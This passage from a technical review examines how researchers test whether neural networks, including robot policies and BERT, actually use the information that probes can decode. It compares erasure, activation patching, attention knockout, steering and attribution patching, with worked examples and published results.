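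Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Let the activation hold two copies of the colour, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and let $a = 3p + 2\,\mathrm{sign}(c_1 + c_2)$, where the sign of zero is zero. For a red bottle at $p = 2$, the arm moves 8. Setting one copy to zero leaves the action at 8, because the other copy keeps the sum positive. Setting both to zero gives 6, and swapping both to blue gives 4. The policy uses colour, but a researcher who deletes only one copy at a time would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

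### Why training does not clear out unused information

Training may leave the colour in place in the first of these policies, even though it is reasonable to expect a real network with limited room to eventually replace it with something useful. When $a = 3p$, the loss has a gradient of exactly zero with respect to $c$, so it creates no pressure to change the colour. Each layer also adds its output to its input (a residual connection), so the colour survives unless some layer learns to subtract it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, puts some pressure on the weights that produce unused features, but none on the stored information itself.

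Ravichander and colleagues tested whether networks keep information that their task does not require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one training set, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

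The probes performed almost equally well on both versions. In a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, a probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where chance is 50%. Across four network designs and all three properties, restricting the training data lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

Much of this information came from pretraining, since the networks started from word vectors already trained on other text. When they started from random vectors instead and were trained on the full data, probing accuracy for tense in the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This is even more relevant to a VLA policy, whose pretrained vision-language model already encodes many distinctions that putting bowls on plates does not require.

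Networks can also encode irrelevant information without pretraining. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues had networks judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. The inserted letter had no bearing on the answer and the networks were not pretrained, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. It was harder to detect in networks with fewer hidden units, although they did the task just as well. The objection is therefore partly right, because networks with less capacity do keep less irrelevant information.

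These experiments show that information can be decodable even when the task does not require it. They do not quite show that the networks left tense unused, because none of them changed the encoded tense and observed the effect on the judgements. The past-tense data also probably included some examples that were not in the past tense, since the automatic labels matched the original probing labels for tense only 89% of the time.

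### Erasing what a probe can find

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened on BERT, a model trained to predict words from their context. For each of six grammatical properties, they erased from BERT's last layer the directions that linear classifiers could use to recognise the property, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. Without any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test its input included the word it had to predict.

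| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
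| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The contrast between parts of speech and phrase boundaries is the clearest result. Probes recovered both far better than guessing, but erasing coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's performance by 32 points, while erasing phrase boundaries did not lower it. The result for dependencies is much less informative, because erasing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations removes nearly everything, and removing directions at random did almost as much damage.

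Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had no significant correlation with a property's importance for prediction (a rank correlation of about 0.09). This does not establish a general law, because with six properties only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. They also caution against comparing the properties' importance, because the number of erased directions differs so much from property to property.

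The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on the task and the layer. When the word BERT had to predict was hidden, BERT got 57.7% correct before anything was erased. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal. Erasing it from a middle layer had a larger effect. Elazar and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier and no longer needs them in the last layer.

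They also found something like the redundant colour. When they erased part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered it with a loss of only 6 to 13 points. The erasure had removed only what a linear classifier could find, so the later layers could presumably rebuild the information from what remained.

### Attention weights and gradients

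Erasure is laborious. Researchers can obtain attention weights and gradients without editing any activations, but neither of them measures use.

Suppose an action token gives an attention weight of 0.9 to token A, which carries $(0, 5)$, and 0.1 to token B, which carries $(20, 0)$. It collects $(2,\; 4.5)$. If the action depends only on the first coordinate, only token B's contribution affects it, despite B's small weight. The weights also don't show which part of a token's content had an effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that attention indicates where a robot policy focuses, but does not establish that those regions are necessary for the action.

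A gradient measures how much the action would change if a variable changed by a tiny amount. The formula for use measures how much the action changes when the variable goes from one actual value to another, so either quantity can be large when the other is small. Take $a = 10\tanh(5c)$, a smooth switch between $-10$ and $+10$. At $c = +1$ the gradient is about 0.009, so the action looks insensitive to colour, but changing $c$ to $-1$ reverses the arm's movement. With $a = 3p + 0.01\sin(1000c)$, the gradient with respect to $c$ can be as large as 10, although no change in $c$ moves the action by more than 0.02.

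### Content-specific use

A positive $U_C$ can still mean very little. An edit that damages the activations will usually change the action too, in the way that a knock on the table changes someone's handwriting. Content-specific use means that the action changes in the direction the new content calls for. If $\pi_{c'}$ is the distribution of suitable actions in the same scene when the value really is $c'$, one way to measure this is

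$$S_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, z),\, \pi_{c'}\big) - D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, z_{c \to c'}),\, \pi_{c'}\big) \Big].$$

$S_C$ is positive if the edit brings the action closer to what $c'$ requires. Suppose the red bottle stands 10 cm to the left of the gripper and the blue one 10 cm to the right, and a researcher swaps the encoded target from red to blue. If the gripper now heads for a point 4 cm to the left instead of 10, that point is 6 cm closer to the blue bottle, so $S_C$ is 6 even though the robot would still miss. If it heads for a point 16 cm to the left, the action has changed by the same amount, but $S_C$ is $-6$.

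*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) traces the idea to work on language models by Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), who wanted interventions to change one factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and test a prediction about the direction of the change. Some of the results in *Amnesic Probing* meet this standard fairly well. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, BERT replaced words such as "and" and "of" with words such as "rotate" and "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb in 200 cases before the erasure and 3,982 after it. A model that can no longer tell which part of speech belongs in the gap would be expected to make this kind of error.

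### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers have a related question, which is when a part of a system represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three widely accepted criteria and turns each into a test on a network's activations $h$:

- Information: a probe can recover the property $Z$ from the activations.
- Use: making $Z$ less recoverable, and leaving other properties alone, makes the output worse "in an expected way".
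- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about $Z$, in which case correcting them improves the output.

The test of use is demanding. The edit $e$ must make every plausible probe $g_Z$ for the property less certain, and leave every plausible probe $g_Y$ for any other property almost unchanged:

$$H\big(g_Z(e(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(e(h))\big) \approx 0.$$

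Harding asks for all plausible probes because nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the property, and a single probe might miss the way they do it. In practice, a researcher can test only some probes and a finite list of other properties, so the evidence can be stronger or weaker.

The phrase "in an expected way" sets the same requirement as content-specific use. Harding gives an example, credited to a referee, in which a model has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. Before the edit, the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the subject's grammatical number brings both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the edit must have disturbed something else.

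Unlike $U_C$, her account counts information as used only if removing it harms the task. A robot policy that moves differently when the wallpaper changes might do better without information about the wallpaper. $U_C$ counts that dependence as use, which seems right for a diagnosis because researchers also want to find harmful dependences.

The third criterion helps to explain failures. If the robot fetches the tomato sauce when the instruction names the BBQ sauce, its activations may encode the wrong target, and correcting them should redirect the arm. They may also encode the right target already, as Jiang and colleagues found, and then there is nothing to correct in those activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and that tying representation to a particular task makes the concept less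 general. That may be a fair point about the concept, but the tie to a task is an advantage in diagnosis because the effect of erasing information can depend on the task. For example, the effect of erasing phrase boundaries in BERT depended on whether it could see the word it had to predict.

### Encoded and read out: the version from neuroscience

Neuroscientists drew a similar distinction from experiments on animals. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proposes reserving the term "neural code" for features of brain activity that both carry information about a stimulus and pass it on to the animal's choice. The paper calls this the intersection of sensory coding and readout.

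A feature can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice and still lie outside the intersection. In the paper's example, an animal sees a green or blue light and has to turn left or right, and two neurons both fire earlier for green. They might, for instance, fire at 9 and 11 milliseconds after a green light and at 19 and 21 after a blue one. The sum of the two times, 20 or 40, identifies the colour. But if the rest of the brain has no record of when the light came on, it can use only the difference between the times, which is $-2$ in both of these cases. Across trials, the difference varies independently of the colour and determines which way the animal turns. The firing times therefore predict both the colour and the choice, even though the choice is unrelated to the colour. The policy with $z = (p + c,\; p - c)$ has the same structure, with one combination of the coordinates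 encoding colour and another driving the action.

To detect this, Panzeri and colleagues compare decoding and behaviour trial by trial. The simplest measure is the share of trials in which a decoder reads the stimulus correctly and the animal chooses correctly. If the decoder is right in 90% of trials and the animal in 80%, both would be right in 72% of trials if their successes were unrelated. A share close to the maximum of 80% means that the animal tends to choose wrongly when the decoder is wrong.

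Even that does not prove use, because the recorded neurons may only hold a copy of a signal that reaches the animal's decision by another route. Proving use requires an intervention, and Panzeri and colleagues describe one by O'Connor and colleagues (2013). Mice licked to report whether their whiskers had found a pole in a certain place. Both the rate and the precise timing of spikes in the touch-sensitive cortex carried information about the pole and the mouse's answer. The researchers then used light to make the neurons fire when there was no pole in that place. Changing the firing rate made the mice report a "virtual pole", but adding precise timing made no further difference, which suggests that the mice used the rate and gained nothing from the timing.

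### Steering can work without showing use

Interventions introduce their own error because experimenters choose the patterns they impose. Panzeri and colleagues warn that patterns that rarely occur in nature can make a feature look more important than it is. They recommend weighting each result by how often the imposed pattern occurs naturally.

The same problem affects steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations to change its output. Steering shows only that the output responds when the activations are pushed in that direction. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) nevertheless takes successful steering along a probe's direction as a sign that a model uses the concept, and *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* reasons similarly. Suppose the arm moves by $a = 3p + 2\max(0,\, c - 4)$, where $c$ is the activation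 for colour. In ordinary operation $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so the second term is zero and colour has no effect. Adding 16 to $c$ for a red bottle, where $c = +1$, moves the arm an extra 26.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, report an effect that may be partly of this kind. They trained probes to predict from a language model's activations what type of event would come next in a story, then steered along the direction for social events. In OLMo, steering could both raise and lower the proportion of social events as intended, at 16 and 32 times the direction's normal standard deviation. An effect produced so far outside the normal range is weak evidence of how OLMo writes a story without steering. In another model, Gemma, the probes worked even better but a smaller pilot found no comparable control, so good decoding does not guarantee that steering will work either.

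Keeping the edit within the normal range does not solve the problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units are $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit encodes the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so the input affects the output only through the third.

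Now take $x = 1$, so $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and copy in the value from a run with $x = 5$, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The first two units each rise by 2, giving $h = (3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Changing the input to $x = 5$ would produce the same output, but the edit produces it through the second unit, which is 0 in every normal run. Replacing both units with their values from the $x = 5$ run would give $(5, 0, 1)$ and leave the output at 1.

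This happens in real language models too. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in a layer of a language model reduced the model's preference for the right name in a sentence by 46.7%. Patching the layer's entire output changed the preference slightly the other way ($-8\%$ on the same scale). Wu and colleagues (2024) reply that such effects can still be meaningful. That may be so, but if patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole layer has almost none, it is hard to argue that the layer normally influences the output through that direction.

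The direction that steers a policy best may be a worse guide to which information the policy uses. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in early work on truthfulness, the difference between the average activations of two classes steered a model clearly better than the direction a classifier had learned. The example of the correlated bottles suggests one possible reason. The difference between averages moves the arm in that example because it shifts the encoded position along with the colour. A classifier that separates the colours by the widest margin has the direction $(0, 1)$, and steering along it leaves the arm where it was, which is the correct result because the policy does not use colour.

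*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) suggests a stricter test: checking whether a successful steering vector recreates an activation that the model computes by itself. For a robot policy, researchers would record the activations when the instruction really names the BBQ sauce and compare them with the edited ones. If the two differ widely, a redirected arm shows that the researchers can control the policy, but not that the policy normally chooses its target that way.

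## Testing use by changing activations inside the network

An ideal test of whether a policy uses a variable would change only the variable's encoded value, but no method does exactly that. Researchers can copy activations from another run, erase the variable, block the attention path that carries it, or shift the activations in a chosen direction. Each method can wrongly suggest that a variable is used or unused, so the conclusion depends heavily on the controls.

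### Interchange

Interchange, or activation patching, replaces activations from one run with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models. For a robot policy it could go like this:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect. The camera images, joint angles and starting noise stay the same, but one instruction names the tomato sauce and the other the BBQ sauce.
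2. Run the policy on the BBQ instruction (the donor) and save its activations.
3. Run it on the tomato instruction (the recipient), but overwrite the activations at one place, such as layer 8 at the tokens of the object's name, with the donor's.
4. Compare the resulting action with the actions from the two unedited runs.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

If $m$ is a number that summarises the action, the share of the difference that the swap transfers is

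$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

Suppose the arm heads for a point 10 cm to the left in the recipient run and 10 cm to the right in the donor run. If it heads for a point 4 cm to the right after the swap, $R$ is $14/20 = 0.7$.

A high share is good evidence of content-specific use, because the action has moved towards what the donor's instruction calls for. How specific the evidence is depends on the pair of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". A donor sentence about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while an Italian version of the original sentence shows where it handles the language. Some studies of VLA policies inject activations from a different task, so the swap can carry over the scene as well as the instruction.

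A low share is harder to interpret. In π0, action tokens can take information from the instruction's tokens in every layer. By layer 12 they may already encode the target, so a swap there would come too late to redirect the arm, even though the policy uses the instruction.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a failing run into a working one tests whether they are necessary, and copying them from a working run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient. The first test shows no effect if another component can produce the action alone, and the second shows no effect if the action also needs another component. Running the experiment in both directions detects components that one direction would miss.

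Some networks also have backup components that take over when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was. Researchers can check for this by corrupting the component and its suspected backups together.

The easiest control to run is a self-swap, in which the donor has the same input as the recipient. If both runs start from the same noise, the action should not change, and any difference comes from rounding or a bug. If the donor run starts from fresh noise, a self-swap in the action expert shows how far the action moves when the instruction stays the same. A swap from a donor with a different instruction has to move the action further than that to count as an effect.

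Another control uses a donor with the wrong content. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests whether particular attention heads (units that each compute their own attention) carry a rule from one prompt to another. Swapping in activations from the matched donor must have a larger effect than using a donor with the same rule but different words, and a larger effect than swapping the same number of randomly chosen heads. For the robot, the wrong donor could be an instruction that names the butter. If that swap also sends the arm towards the BBQ sauce, the original swap probably just disturbed the policy.

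*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the way the input is corrupted and the choice of metric can both change the conclusions drawn about a model. It recommends replacing words with comparable words, and gives tentative evidence that some other corruptions make the model behave abnormally.

### Erasure

Elazar and colleagues obtained their results on BERT with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an algorithm from *Null It Out* (2020). The researcher trains a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict the variable, then removes from every activation the part that the classifier responds to:

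$$z \leftarrow (I - W^{+}W)\,z,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. A new classifier may still find the variable along other directions, so the researcher trains another one and removes its directions too. This continues until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

Each round also deletes anything else that lies along those directions. According to *LEACE* (2023), 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, but a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than chance.

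LEACE, the method that this paper introduces, rests on a theorem. No linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss (the usual kind in training classifiers) than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change:

$$r(z) = z - M^{+} P M\,\big(z - \mathbb{E}[z]\big).$$

Here $M$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the variable after rescaling, and $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the BERT experiment, LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

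Even such a small edit can remove information other than its target. Suppose the policy with $z = (p, c)$ and $a = 3p$ sees red bottles on the right 90% of the time and blue ones on the left 90% of the time. LEACE then turns $(p, c)$ into $(p - 0.8c,\; 0)$, because position predicts colour, so it must change too. For a red bottle on the right, the action falls from 3 to 0.6, although the policy never used colour. Removing random directions would not expose this mistake. Fitting LEACE on scenes where colour and position are unrelated would prevent it, because the result is then $(p, 0)$ and the action stays at 3.

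Elazar and colleagues used a second control besides random directions. They gave the erased label back to the network, retrained the layers after the erasure, and took recovered performance as evidence that the missing label explained the damage. The bottle policy would also pass this test, since the retrained layers could recover the position by adding $0.8c$ back. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a network can use the label to make up for unrelated damage.

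The choice of erasure method can reverse a conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. After they erased fine-grained parts of speech with INLP, BERT predicted 14.6% of words correctly. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 4.9%, so this result was no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. With LEACE, accuracy fell from about 94% to 71.0%, while random removal left it at 94.0%, which is evidence that BERT does use them.

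However, random directions are a weak control in the LEACE comparison. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space usually carries little of the variation between activations, so removing 45 of them has almost no effect. A fairer control would remove directions that carry as much variance as the erased ones.

Erasure can also leave the variable behind. Suppose an activation is always 0 for blue bottles, while for red ones it is 1 in 90% of cases and $-9$ in the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But a later layer that applies a threshold of 0.5 will pick out 90% of red bottles and no blue ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes more generally that a linear score can still rank examples informatively when the group averages are equal. It also separates erasing a variable across a whole dataset from erasing it within each task. If red raises an activation in one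 task and lowers it in another, the overall averages can match while the colour stays easy to decode within each task.

Later layers may also reconstruct a variable that was erased at one layer. *LEACE* therefore describes a procedure that erases the variable at every layer, fitting each eraser to activations changed by the earlier erasures. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, which ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods prevent linear prediction of part of speech, so presumably much of the older method's extra loss comes from damage to other information.

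If erasing a variable at one place in the network doesn't change the action, this shows at most that the policy did not need the part of the variable that the eraser removed there.

### Checking what an edit changed

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, examine the edited activations before they look at the output. They train separate validation probes on data that the editing method has not seen. Completeness is how close the probe for the target variable $Z$ comes to the intended result, and selectivity is how little the probe for another variable $Y$ changes:

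$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}_Z, P_Z^{*}), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_Y, P_Y)}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

The hats mark the probes' predictions after the edit, and $P_Y$ is the prediction for $Y$ before it. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and $m$ is the largest shift possible. The goal $P_Z^{*}$ is certainty about the new value for an edit that replaces a value, and equal probability for every value for an erasure. For erasures, the formula also rescales the distance so that $C$ still runs from 0 to 1. $R$ is the edit's overall reliability.

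For example, after a swap from tomato to BBQ sauce, one probe might give the BBQ sauce a probability of 80%, so $C = 0.8$. If another probe's confidence that the bottle stands on the left drops from 90% to 60%, then $S = 1 - 0.3/0.9 \approx 0.67$ and $R \approx 0.73$.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys", where the verb has to agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They edited the encoded number (singular or plural) of the subject and checked whether the number of the other noun stayed the same. These are results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

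| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces the value (linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces the value (gradient-based) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of the boundary instead of erasing the information they detect. Canby and colleagues suggest that replacement works better than erasure because the result has a counterpart in natural language. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a real sentence, but English has no noun without a number. Similarly, it is easy to write an instruction that names a different bottle, but hard to write one for the same task that names no object. That seems a good reason to prefer replacement when studying instructions.

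The comparison may slightly understate the completeness of erasure. As Canby and colleagues note, the validation probes were not trained on erased activations, so probe errors could account for some of the low scores. The ranking also depends on the layer. In layers 1 to 9, the gradient-based methods were more reliable than AlterRep. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to the larger language model Llama-3-8B, where a new replacement method reached perfect completeness, though this means only that a probe decodes the new value.

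### Attention knockout

Attention knockout closes a route between tokens. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik} + b_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score that the network computes and $b_{ij}$ is normally zero. Setting $b_{ij}$ to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so nothing passes directly from $j$ to $i$. To test whether the action tokens take the target straight from the instruction, a researcher can block them from attending to the object's name in some or all layers and compare the actions.

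Blocking attention to a token can change the action even if the token's content has no effect on it, because the attention weights always add up to 1 and blocking one token raises the weights of the others. Suppose again that an action token gives a weight of 0.9 to token A, which carries $(0, 5)$, and 0.1 to token B, which carries $(20, 0)$, and that the action depends only on the first coordinate of the weighted sum. Blocking A raises B's weight to 1 and the first coordinate from 2 to 20, so A looks very important although its content adds nothing to that coordinate. To avoid this, the researcher can keep the original weights and replace only the content that A delivers with content from a donor run.

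If the action stays the same after a knockout, the information may have reached the action tokens by another route. In π0, image tokens can attend to the instruction, so they can pass the target's name to the action tokens, and the researcher has to block that route too. If the knockout does change the action, that doesn't by itself show that the action depends on which target was named, because the knockout removes the name without supplying another one.

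### Steering

As a formula, steering along a direction $v$ with a strength $\alpha$ is

$$z' = z + \alpha v.$$

Success is evidence of control, but not necessarily of use. If nothing changes, the direction, the layer or the strength may have been wrong.

The standard control is a random direction of the same length, but this can also change the output. When Jung and colleagues steered a language model's stories, a random direction lowered the proportion of social events by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the same strengths, their chosen direction raised the proportion by 23.7 and 33.9 points relative to the random one. They caution that a single random direction is a limited control, since others might behave differently.

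Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied a form of steering to robots in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Each unit in a feed-forward layer (the computation that follows attention) adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. The team chose units whose vectors point towards words such as "slow" or "fast" and set that amount to a constant. With OpenVLA in simulation, the gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. This comparison doesn't show whether the "fast" units sped the robot up or the "slow" ones slowed it down.

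Experiments on a physical arm with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, suggest the latter. Intervening on "slow" units gave the slowest movements and intervening on "low" units gave the lowest, but "fast" and "high" units gave results close to those without intervention. Intervening on randomly chosen units also changed little, so general disturbance is a less likely explanation for the slow and low results. The speed test was open-loop, meaning the arm carried out only the unedited actions while the team recorded what each edited policy would have done.

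How well steering works seems to depend on the policy. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues steered π0.5 reliably in closed loop with small linear edits. But in OpenVLA, they found that linear probes did not separate action-relevant features well.

An edit can also be tested against an edit meant for a different target. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a small network to predict the motion of two colliding objects. To change one object's velocity, they edited the network's 192-number state once, along four directions. They then let the network predict 12 steps without further correction. The velocity edits passed controls that included no edit, a random edit and an edit for a different target. Position edits failed the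 controls for specificity.

### Activations that the network never produces

Most of these methods can create activations that never occur in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens with interchange in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate from one natural point, $(1, 0)$, into another, $(0, 1)$, gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates between natural points eventually produces a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

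They found the same problem in practice with three common methods, including one that adds the difference between two class averages. In each case, the edited activations lay further from the natural ones than natural samples lay from each other. The results can still be right, because the abnormal part does not affect the output if it lies along a direction that the later layers ignore. But the abnormal part can also activate a normally dormant part of the network, as in the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues.

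A researcher can measure this distance for every edit and compare it with the distance between unedited runs. It also helps to repeat the test with a different kind of method. If swapping in the name of the BBQ sauce redirects the arm, and blocking the attention route from the name stops the arm from following the instruction, a single artefact is unlikely to explain both results. Agreement between two versions of steering would be weaker evidence, because both can have the same fault.

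### Attribution patching

Interchange needs a new run for every place that the researcher wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the gradient:

$$\text{effect at layer } \ell \;\approx\; \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\, \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $a_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ in the clean and corrupted runs, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a measure of the output, such as its error. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of layers.

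The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the two activations. For the policy $a = 10\tanh(5c)$, the estimated effect of changing $c$ from $+1$ to $-1$ is about $-0.018$, while the true effect is about $-20$. So any estimate, small or large, needs to be checked by actually swapping the activations.

### Corrupted instructions in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

Wulff and Cangelosi compared attribution patching with interchange on two VLA policies. They drew their 10,000 moments at random from 378 demonstrations of LIBERO's ten long tasks, and corrupted the instruction in five ways:

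- a synonym replaced a noun or verb, as with "cup" for "mug"
- a more general term replaced it, as with "drinking vessel" for "mug"
- directions switched, so that "left" became "right"
- the name of an object absent from the scene replaced a noun, as with "toaster" or "trombone"
- an empty string replaced the whole instruction

For each corruption, they copied clean activations into the corrupted run, one layer of the action expert at a time, just after the attention step. They measured how this changed the predicted movement's error relative to the human demonstration. They also ran attribution patching on all layers and checked some of them with interchange.

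In attribution patching, switched directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both policies, especially layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T. GR00T was more sensitive to nouns than to verbs, while π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs. In GR00T, naming an absent object, such as a trombone, had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This is odd if GR00T uses the noun to find its target, because only the absent object makes the task impossible. GR00T may have been reacting partly to unfamiliar wording.

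A policy's error rises if it becomes erratic, but also if it correctly follows the changed instruction. For example, if the instruction now names the right plate and the policy moves towards it, the error rises because the demonstrator went to the left plate. The study therefore gives evidence of use but not of content-specific use, and Wulff and Cangelosi state that it does not establish whether the policies interpret the language correctly. They also did not measure task success. Switching directions was possible only for instructions that contain one, so those samples come from fewer tasks than the others, and some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

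They also compared the clean and corrupted activations directly, with centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its common linear form, for matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per sample and each column centred on zero,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities between samples is the same in both sets. In GR00T, switched directions barely lowered CKA, despite their large effects on the error. The empty string lowered it most.

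Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words such as "left" and "right" lie close together in the network's activations, so a small change there has a large effect on the action. That is plausible, but CKA may also understate the change. Suppose one coordinate is $+1$ for left and $-1$ for right, and the corruption reverses its sign in every sample. All similarities between samples stay the same, so CKA is exactly 1, even if the arm now moves the opposite way. CKA is therefore poor at detecting a consistent reversal, and a high value does not justify skipping the intervention.

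Attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with interchange results in GR00T, but only 0.09 in π0.5. The worst disagreements in π0.5 were cases where the two methods gave opposite signs. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but interchange found effects between about $-0.05$ and $-0.35$. Leaving out the cases with opposite signs raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, which was still not statistically significant. Attribution patching is therefore a much less trustworthy guide to which layers matter in π0.5 than in GR00T, except where interchange confirmed its estimates. Even there, the size of an effect is safer to interpret than its sign, because the paper describes the direction of the comparison inconsistently.

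### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Decodable information does guide behaviour in some cases. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. They asked whether the network plans ahead, even though it learned by trial and error and has no separate component for predicting what its moves will do.

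They began with linear probes. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Each probe received only the 32 activations at its square's position. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, so the network had computed something about the agent's future moves that was not easy to decode from the input. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

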